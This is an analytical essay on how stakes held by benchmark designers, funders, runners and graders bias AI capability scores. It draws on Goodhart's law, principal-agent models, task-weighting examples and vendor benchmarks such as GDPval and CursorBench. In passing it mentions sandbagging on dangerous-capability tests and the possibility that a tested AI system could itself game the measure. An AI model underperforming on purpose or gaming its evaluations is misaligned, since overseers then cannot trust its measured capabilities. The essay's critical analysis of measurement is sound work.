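# Why benchmark scores fail as measures of capability when the test-maker has a stake in the result

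## What a benchmark score claims, and who can have a stake in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them to help classify the most capable models. Many of the people who design, fund, own, run, grade or publish these tests gain from a particular result, and that interest can make the score misrepresent what the system can do. The same problem arose earlier in drug trials, school examinations, credit ratings and pollution audits.

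On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with those words. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A reader who takes the score and Brockman's remark together infers from a near-perfect result on some games that the model can do most paid work.

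ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, did not take that step. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. The 99.9% came from a set-up that used OpenAI's features for retaining earlier reasoning; in the foundation's standard set-up, the same model scored 62.7%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%.

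The research group Epoch AI meanwhile tested leading models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. A few tasks from one organisation are also a narrow test. Both results can be accurate, since they measure different things, but neither supports a claim about "most economically valuable work" without further argument.

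### Capability, proxy and construct validity

A system's capability is what it can do across the whole range of tasks that a score represents. That range is usually unlimited, so nobody can observe capability directly. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for capability. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

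*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems, but are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning. The questions and scoring are the same in both cases, so validity depends on the claim as well as the test, and a press release can make a broader claim than the score supports.

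Small features of a proxy can matter a good deal. AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on such problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

### The parts of a score

In its simplest form, a score is a sum:

score = capability + systematic bias + random error

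Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the quality nobody can observe, ξ is any predictable gap between that quality and the score, and ε is noise. B is how well the questions separate the leading models from one another. Raising B shrinks the noise but doesn't change ξ, which isn't divided by B.

The same holds for the number of questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field is half algebra and half geometry, and a system solves 80% of algebra problems and 60% of geometry problems. Its capability in the field is 70%. The test-maker draws questions at random, but each has a 75% chance of being algebra. The expected score is therefore 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%, a bias of five points. The random error depends on the number of questions, n, and has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / n).

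| Questions | Standard error | Range that holds about 95% of scores | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 66.5% to 83.5% | +5 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 70.8% to 79.2% | +5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 74.2% to 75.8% | +5 points |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. The usual error bar covers only the random error, so the larger test is worse in one respect. With 100 questions the range still includes the true figure of 70%, but with 10,000 it is too narrow to include it, and a reader becomes very sure of a wrong number.

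A second system with the opposite strengths, 60% in algebra and 80% in geometry, also has a capability of 70% but would score about 65% on this test. The two systems are equally capable, yet their scores differ by ten points. If the bias were the same for both, their ranking would still be correct and only the level of their scores would be wrong.

This kind of bias can arise without anyone intending it. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. Testing it on ten times as many X-rays would have given about the same misleading score if drains were just as common in the positive images.

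### Who makes a score, and what each can gain

Somebody has to design, fund, own, run and grade a test and publish the results, and one organization can do all of this. For example, OpenAI chose the occupations for GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations, paid professionals to write the tasks, ran the models, recruited the experts who graded the models' work and published the results (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

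The designer of a benchmark decides which tasks count. If the designer also sells a system, choosing tasks that suit it brings in customers. A university researcher may have no product to sell, but gains citations and attention when the leading models fail a new test and laboratories want to pass it.

Funding matters because good tests are expensive. The GDPval experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. Esposito and Zhang observe that regulators, buyers and competitors all benefit from an accurate benchmark without paying for it, so a private producer recovers only part of the benchmark's value and spends too little on accuracy. Those who pay anyway will often have another reason, perhaps a say in what is tested, early access to the questions or a score to advertise.

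The owner keeps the questions and answers, decides who may see them and chooses when to retire the test. The owner's fees and influence last only while the test still separates one model from another, so the owner has a reason to release a harder version once models reach the top scores. ARC-AGI is in its third generation, and ARC Prize is already considering the next. Good measurement also requires harder versions at that point, so readers can conclude little from the motive alone.

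Whoever runs a test chooses the prompts, the tools and the amount of computing power. For the Astra launch page, OpenAI ran its own models and reported each test's highest score at any effort level. The grader decides what counts as a right answer. An outside firm may hope for another contract, and a developer that grades a competitor stands to gain by scoring it lower. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, OpenAI scored Anthropic's Claude models using its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

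The press also publishes benchmark scores, and it gains readers from striking numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met or exceeded human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, and identified the test as OpenAI's. Other coverage was less careful. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story set Astra's 99.9% beside an older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the two figures came from different set-ups.

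A test-maker's stake does not determine the score. When OpenAI published the first GDPval results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than a human professional's. OpenAI still had an interest in how well models scored overall, since a company that sells AI for office work benefits when any such model comes close to the professionals.

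The most common stake favours a high score. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high ARC-AGI score. But a developer gains from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities if a high one could bring its model under stricter rules. Deliberately underperforming on such tests is called sandbagging.

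Some people gain from a hard test regardless of which model scores highest. Esposito and Zhang argue that only very difficult questions, written by scarce experts, still separate the best models. Their wage data come from micro1, a platform that recruits such experts, where the wage premium was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest. The argument may well be right, but micro1 can expect more business if benchmark makers accept it.

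Any of these stakes can bias a score without anyone cheating. A designer who works for a software company knows software tasks best and writes good ones. A team that gets a disappointing score looks for a bug in the test, which it has less reason to do when the score is pleasing. Each decision can be defensible, and together they can still benefit the party that made them.

### Adapting to a test and shaping a test

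Complaints about "gaming" usually confuse two problems. In the first, the test stays fixed and the test-taker adapts to it, for instance by training on similar questions until the score rises faster than the ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the second, the test-maker shapes the test around a test-taker that hasn't changed.

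Esposito and Zhang keep the two apart in their model of a firm's choices. The firm collects a reward that depends on its score. It can spend effort on real quality, on optimisation for the particular benchmark, or on influence over the benchmark's design. Influence works through the weight of each question:

new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

The firm's effort to influence the test is ℓ, the openness of the design process to that influence is λ, and a indicates whether the question favours the firm. When a question is either included in the test or left out, the formula describes selection, which the two authors think is the more common form in practice. They conclude that the incentive to influence a test grows with the reward for a good score and with λ. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size in any real benchmark.

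Adaptation and slanted selection need different remedies. In the algebra and geometry test, if the system had memorised the questions, its score would drop on a fresh set. If the test-maker had tilted the mixture towards algebra, the system would score 75% again on a fresh set with the same mixture. Keeping the questions secret protects against adaptation but doesn't correct a slanted selection. An independent panel could correct the mixture, but would not stop a developer from drilling its model on whatever the panel published. A developer that owns the test its model takes can both slant the selection and drill the model on the questions.

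### How weak validity is without a stake

Interested parties are not to blame for every bad benchmark. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them by keyword and automatic screening, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Nearly every paper had a weakness. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The tasks came solely from data that happened to be at hand in 12.3% of cases, and partly from such data in another 27.0%.

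These judgements are somewhat uncertain, because agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two reviewers read (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that company laboratories release without peer review, where commercial stakes are likely to be largest. The review is therefore useful as a rough baseline, since it mostly covers mainstream academic work, whose authors have careers to advance but often no model to sell. It still found that about half of the papers made no case for validity.

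In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label produced similar rankings. For safety labels, the rankings often agreed only weakly, perhaps because the tests are poor or because test-makers understand the same word differently. For capability labels such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label.

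One of their cases is BBQ, a test for social bias. Its accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company that improves its model's reasoning may therefore also get a better bias score without planning to.

Epoch found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample of other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list one as verified, three as flawed and four as having too little information for a verdict. Epoch has benchmarks of its own, so it is not a disinterested reviewer.

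A flaw in a developer's benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the developer's interest caused it. But a stake can make errors consistently favour the same party. Careless errors favour different systems on different tests, so some of them cancel out across many tests. More tests from the same maker will not remove errors that come from a stake, just as more questions did not remove the five points. Finding these errors requires comparing results from an interested and a disinterested examiner of the same system, or results from before and after somebody acquired a stake.

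## How pressure on a score separates it from ability

After the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him whether the demand for money was predictable. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that he found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone seemed enough to control the money supply. Once the limits were gone, lending and the money supply grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the relationship predicted. Goodhart thinks the policy change explains much of this. Banks could now compete for deposits, and offered such attractive rates that some customers borrowed money just to deposit it again.

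Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart noticed that the failure was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank preferred as an indicator. In Britain that was a broad measure, while a narrower one, M1, behaved as before. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on "limited empirical observation".

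The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. The Fordham Institute, an education policy organisation, traces it to his December 1976 article, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, if a school drills its pupils for an exam, the results no longer show how much they know, and the pupils also miss other lessons.

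The best-known wording is anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with making it popular. This wording is also the most sweeping of the three, because under it any measure fails as soon as it becomes a target, while Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell described damage that grows with use. Taken literally, it implies that every benchmark developers try to do well on is useless.

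### Four ways for a score to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that pressure on a measure can make it fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples are mostly about wind speeds and school tests, but all four can occur in AI benchmarks.

Regressional failure can occur without bad intentions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Similarly, a buyer who compares fifty models on one benchmark and picks the highest scorer will usually get a good model that was also lucky with the questions and will probably do a little worse on new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

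In an extremal failure, the score tracks ability over the ordinary range but not at the top. Suppose 3% of the stored answers in a mathematics benchmark are wrong. Among models that score between 40% and 90%, the higher scorer is usually better at mathematics. But a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 97%. A model that scores 99% must have given some of the wrong stored answers, most likely because it had seen them. This failure can't be predicted from scores in the ordinary range, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

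The causal variant arises when someone acts on a feature that accompanies ability but does not produce it. In an economics dialogue from Lancaster University, policymakers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, and couples marry and have children anyway. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example involving a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be long, so the rating model may learn to favour length. Anyone who then selects answers by its ratings gets longer ones that are no better. If a benchmark uses such a model as its grader, a developer can raise a system's score by making its answers wordier.

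Adversarial failure involves a second party that has its own aims and knows which measure others will use. If buyers choose models by their scores on a public programming benchmark, a developer can train on close copies of its tasks and win customers without making its model better at programming in general. The developer can also deliberately cause any of the other three failures. In principle, the system under test could be the adversary too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that case out on the grounds that the models it used in 2022 were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for later models.

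### How much ability a high score implies

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that ability and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent of each other. Measure both from their averages, so that an average system has a score of 0. The expected ability of a system with a given score is then

expected ability = score × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

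If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 3 units above average has an expected ability of 1.5, and the other 1.5 units are error.

Now suppose developers begin to train for the test, some much more intensively than others, and the variance of the error triples. The fraction falls to 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter, so a score of 3 implies an expected ability of only 0.75. A system would have to score 6 to have an expected ability of 1.5, which previously took a score of 3. A higher score still implies higher expected ability, but each extra point raises it by half as much as before.

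Training for a test makes its scores less informative because some developers train harder than others, and readers usually can't see how much each score gained. If training had added exactly 2 units to every score, the average would also have risen by 2, and a system's distance from the average would have been as informative as before.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to beat, because a reader can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores in this way. But the right discount depends on the variance of the error. A reader who assumes equal variances after the error's variance has tripled will expect 1.5 when the correct figure is 0.75. The developers know best how hard they trained for the test, and they have little reason to publish that information.

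Error may also depend on ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi use a more general fraction,

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of ability, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if weaker systems tend to have larger errors in their favour. That could happen if developers with weaker models were more desperate for a good result. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = −0.5, the fraction is one sixth, and a score of 3 implies an expected ability of only 0.5.

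All of these figures assume a normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero as the selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. When errors instead follow a power law, enormous errors are rare but far from negligible. If the error also has a thicker tail of extreme values than the goal does, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative, so a higher score tends to mean a worse system.

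A leaked answer key produces errors of this kind. Most systems in a comparison might score within a few points of their true level, while a mediocre one that has seen the answers scores forty points too high. That one system hardly affects the average, but it comes first in the ranking, where buyers and journalists look.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how narrowly one can safely select when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, they advise selecting no more narrowly than roughly the top half. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no benchmark is likely to have with the ability it stands for. The rule comes from a simplified model, so the exact figures mean little for a real benchmark, but anyone who buys the top-ranked model is selecting much more narrowly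 than the rule advises.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

Campbell also worried that pressure on a score changes the work itself, as well as making the score less accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of how this happens. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

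In the model, an employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") who divides effort between several tasks. Take two tasks, with effort t₁ on the first and t₂ on the second. Only the first affects the measured score, and the agent earns α for each unit of it. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), though the agent enjoys some work and would do a certain amount of each task without a reward. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

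marginal cost of t₁ = α

marginal cost of t₂ = 0

Suppose the tasks compete for the same time and attention, so that more work on one makes work on the other more costly. When α rises, the agent does more of the measured task. That pushes the marginal cost of the unmeasured task above zero, while its reward is still nothing, so the agent cuts back on it until the marginal cost is zero again. In symbols, the unmeasured effort changes with the reward at the rate

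−C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

where C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The model's assumptions make the denominator positive. Whenever C₁₂ is positive, therefore, a stronger reward reduces the unmeasured work.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. A team can put effort t₁ into improving its model on the skills in a benchmark and effort t₂ into making it reliable in daily use, which the benchmark leaves out. The marginal costs are t₁ + ½t₂ − 3 for the benchmark skills and t₂ + ½t₁ − 3 for reliability. Setting the marginal cost of reliability to zero gives t₂ = 3 − ½t₁, so each extra unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of reliability work. The product's worth to its users is √(t₁ × t₂), so they need both.

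| Reward per unit of score | Work on benchmark skills | Work on reliability | Worth of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The score improves in every row, so someone who saw only the second column would report steady progress. A small reward also makes the product slightly better, because the team works harder overall. But at a reward of 1.5, the score has doubled and the product is worth the same as at the start, and at 3, the score has tripled and the product is worthless.

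Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large a reward the employer should offer. The employer has to subtract the value of the unmeasured work displaced from the value of the extra measured work. In the example, each extra unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of reliability work, so if reliability work is worth more than twice as much as benchmark work, the employer does best to discourage benchmark work. When the agent's cost depends only on total effort, any positive reward for one task draws all effort away from the other. If the neglected task is essential, the best contract is then a fixed wage, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

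Some evidence for the model comes from business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives on commission in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring individual sales, roughly as the model implies. But this is a correlation between firms' circumstances and their contracts, and it doesn't show how anyone's effort changed when the reward did.

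The model also fits AI development imperfectly. A single employer can switch to a fixed wage if a bonus does harm, but the rewards for a high benchmark score come from customers, investors and the press, who can't all agree to ignore the score.

### When the party under pressure controls the measure

A developer that controls the benchmark can shape the test as well as adapt to it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this adds a third task that raises the score but does nothing for the product. The developer will work on this task until another hour of it would raise the score no more than another hour spent on the model. Training a better model can take months and a lot of computing power, while choosing different questions may take an afternoon. If nobody else checks the choice, a developer that cares only about the score will change the questions first.

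The system that solves 80% of algebra problems and 60% of geometry problems has an expected score of 60 + 20p, where p is the share of algebra in the test. The test-maker can set that score anywhere from 60% to 80% by choosing p, without changing the system. A rival with the opposite strengths has an expected score of 80 − 20p, so it leads by 20 points on an all-geometry test and trails by 20 on an all-algebra test. Each score is accurate for the test used, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would find no error.

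In the crudest form of this, somebody sets the measure directly and leaves the goal alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "metric manipulation" and give the example of a teacher who changes grades. They add in a note that the example assumes the teacher controls the measure, and that the case would be different if someone else controlled it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in that second position, who gave pupils in Greenville, South Carolina, answers to questions on a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. She had to break the rules because the state had written the test, whereas a test-maker can often get the same benefit from a decision it is entitled to make.

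When a company controls the measure, there is also one less way to notice the problem. Goodhart could see his equation fail because he had estimated it before anybody relied on it and could compare the two periods. A benchmark designed by the company it favours may have been under pressure from the start. Its scores could therefore have tracked ability poorly from the first day, leaving no decline for anyone to observe.

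Readers also can't count on whoever sets a target to police it. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observes that authorities often want to show that their targets have been met, so they may tolerate manipulation by the people they regulate. A benchmark's owner has a similar incentive when a record score brings the benchmark attention, even if the owner has no model to sell.

According to a 2007 column in Education Week, what counted as "advanced" on school tests in some American states barely reached "basic" in others. A state can move pupils into a higher category by lowering the cutoff. The column doesn't establish that any state set its cutoff for that purpose, and states may honestly disagree about what children should know, but parents couldn't tell from the labels alone which explanation was right.

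### Does Goodhart's law prove too much?

A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. People prepare for driving tests and other exams, but the results can still be good evidence of ability. Machine learning also depends on a measure that stays useful under pressure. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its error on a fixed set of examples. That error is only a proxy for performance on new data, and few measures come under more pressure.

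El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, as a case of Goodhart's law. They also point out that modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do very well on new data, which classical theory did not predict. So heavy pressure on a proxy can produce the ability it stands for. This is a serious objection to Strathern's wording, and to dismissing a benchmark just because developers aim at it.

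It is much less of a problem for the weaker claims. In the regression example, tripling the variance of the error only halved the expected ability at a score of 3, from 1.5 to 0.75. Majka and El-Mhamdi define a "benign" Goodhart's law for cases like this. If ability and error are both normal and ability varies more than error, the correlation between score and ability among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but expected ability keeps rising with the score. Very high scores are then little help in deciding which of two leading systems is better, but they still show that both are good.

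In their example at the other extreme, errors follow a power law, and large ones occur mainly where ability is low. As the required score rises, the expected ability of those who reach it falls towards zero. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts expected ability to about a quarter. The results at both extremes are mathematically sound, so the law alone can't determine how much ability a given benchmark score indicates. That depends on the errors and on who could have caused them.

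The Fordham Institute makes a similar point about schools. It reads Campbell as believing that measurement is essential and that people should protect the statistics from manipulation, although opponents of standardised tests often quote his law as a reason to abandon them. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how well the protection works.

### When a score under pressure stays informative

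A high score remains good evidence of ability if real differences between systems are large compared with the errors in their scores, and if huge errors are very unlikely. Keeping the answers secret removes one source of huge errors. It also helps if developers put about the same effort into raising their scores, since equal gains leave the gaps between systems unchanged. How accurate the rankings remain in practice is a separate question from how accurate the scores remain.

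For a score to keep measuring ability, the work that raises the score must also build the ability. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depended on the two tasks competing for effort. If practice at one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a reward for the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one as well. A developer that improves its model's general reasoning to pass a mathematics test may get a better legal assistant too, whereas one that has its model memorise the solutions will not. A broad test with unfamiliar questions makes memorising less rewarding, so general improvement becomes the more attractive option.

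Manipulation does less harm if the test-maker knows what it costs. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, consider a statistical model that is fitted to honest data and then used to judge people who alter their data to get a better result. If the cost of altering the data is known, the designer can work out how much people would alter their data under each possible formula and choose the formula that predicts best on the altered data. For some kinds of cost, this makes the prediction immune to manipulation. Applying the method to a benchmark would require knowing what it would cost each developer to raise its score without improving its model, which outsiders seldom know.

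The measure must also be outside the control of anyone who benefits from a high score. Otherwise, the developer can replace the questions, change the scoring or, as with private test variants, choose which of its results to publish after seeing them.

A second measure that nobody has a reason to inflate is a useful check. The economist Derek Neal, in *Information Economics and Education Policy* (2013), separates statistics that governments collect to monitor social conditions from those they use to hold agencies to account. The first kind can serve as a check on the second. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that in American schools, gains on high-stakes state tests do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes. Inflation may not explain the whole gap, since pupils may try less hard when little depends on the result, and the two tests may cover different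 material. But if a model's score rises sharply on the benchmark its developer advertises and hardly moves on a comparable one that nobody advertises, the larger gain needs an explanation before anyone treats it as ability.

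## Choosing what to test

On the test of algebra and geometry, the mixture of questions alone could decide which of two systems came first. A broader benchmark gives its designer more ways to choose the winner, with every answer still marked correctly. Suppose a benchmark covers coding, writing and mathematics, and two invented models get these scores:

| | Coding | Writing | Mathematics | Average, equal weights | Average, coding counted twice |
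|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 | 60 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

With equal weights, B leads by 1.7 points. If coding counts twice, A leads by 2.5. If coding has a weight of w and the other two subjects share the rest equally, A scores 55 + 25w and B scores 65 regardless of w, so A leads when coding makes up more than 40% of the total. Either weighting is easy to defend, because equal weights look neutral and a company with many programmers as customers can say that coding matters more to them.

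The designer can in effect count coding twice without announcing any weights, either by writing 200 coding questions and 100 in each of the other subjects or by splitting coding into two subjects. Leaving a subject out can also make A win, by 70 to 67.5 without mathematics or by 65 to 62.5 without writing. Even with equal weights, the designer can change the result by choosing the questions within each subject. If some of the coding questions used a programming language in which B performs poorly, and B's coding score fell to 55, its average would drop to 61.7 and A would win again.

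No weighting is correct for everyone. A buyer who wants a writing assistant should choose B even if A has the higher total. If the test-maker publishes the score for each subject, readers can apply their own weights, but they still won't have a score for any subject the test-maker left out.

### How often the choice of tasks changes the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, looked for this effect in real benchmarks. They took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark at the time, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another. Many of the models were variations on one design, so their scores were probably close, which makes a ranking easier to change.

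On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five individual tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. It won because it did fairly well on everything. In two of the four cases where they left out a single task, another model took first place. They also found that VTAB, an image benchmark, accidentally counts one kind of picture twice in its average, because two of its 19 tasks use the same pictures.

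More recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, suggests that a sensible selection of tasks often ranks agents in much the same order as the whole benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared the two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. Most selection methods could reach about 0.99 in favourable conditions. But the correlation fell as low as 0.54 when tasks were chosen at random, while for tasks of medium difficulty it averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. A designer who has already seen the scores could try many selections and keep a favourable one, so the worst cases matter more when the designer has a stake in the result.

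The choice of tasks can also favour one kind of system when nobody is trying to sell it. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this suits Transformers, the design behind most language models, and that other plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. This may be because elite Western institutions produced most of the popular datasets.

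### What influence over a test is worth

In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a firm can shift the weights of a benchmark by spending effort, ℓ, and the shift is larger if the design process is more open to influence, λ. Their full account also includes what the firm gains and pays:

payoff = R(s) − C(e₁, e₂) − κ(ℓ)

R(s) is the reward for a score of s. C is the cost of working on the AI system, which depends on e₁, the effort spent on real quality, and e₂, the effort spent on the particular benchmark. κ is the cost of influencing the test. The firm buys influence until one more unit costs as much as it earns.

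The invented models show how this works. Let A's developer raise the weight of coding from one third to 1/3 + λℓ, with the other subjects sharing the remainder. Each unit of influence then adds 25λ points to A's score. Suppose every point is worth r to the developer and influence costs kℓ²/2, so that each further unit is more expensive than the last. The developer's best choice is

ℓ = 25λr / k

and the weight of coding rises by λℓ, or 25λ²r/k. Doubling the reward doubles this shift. Doubling λ quadruples it, because the developer tries harder and each attempt also achieves more. Making the process half as open would cut the shift to a quarter, whereas halving the reward would only cut it in half. The exact figures depend on the cost I have assumed for the example, but a less open process both weakens each attempt and discourages further ones.

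If customers reward only first place, A's developer needs to move the weight of coding just past 40% and has no reason to raise it further. A developer whose model is far behind on every subject has no reason to try, since no weighting would put it first. The incentive to influence the weights is therefore strongest when the leading systems are close.

Esposito and Zhang call slanted design "the normal condition" wherever the seller of a product also controls its test. Besides weighting, they mention methods such as leaving out certain kinds of failure or retiring questions that have become unfavourable. Their data from micro1, which sells expert labour, can't show how common slanted design is, because the data cover what experts earn rather than who chose the questions.

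### Models launched on their makers' own tests

A developer that builds its own benchmark can choose what to test without having to influence anybody. Cursor, which sells a programming tool that runs other companies' models, released its own model, Composer, in October 2025. Cursor's *Composer* reported "frontier coding results" on Cursor Bench, a set of real requests that the company's engineers and researchers had made to coding agents. The results grouped competitors into classes and showed only the best model in each. According to a footnote, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both did better than Composer on Cursor's own test. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to call the model directly from a program, so outsiders would have had trouble running other tests on it.

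A later version, Composer 2, came third on the company's benchmark in March 2026, behind two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. For its successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor published results on its own test beside two public ones:

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, competitors at default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench 3.1, competitors at higher settings | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
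| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Composer 2.5 comes first only on Cursor's test, and only when the other models run at their default settings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 leads it by more than 13 points. Cursor's choice of tasks may favour its own model, or its tasks may measure something the public tests don't.

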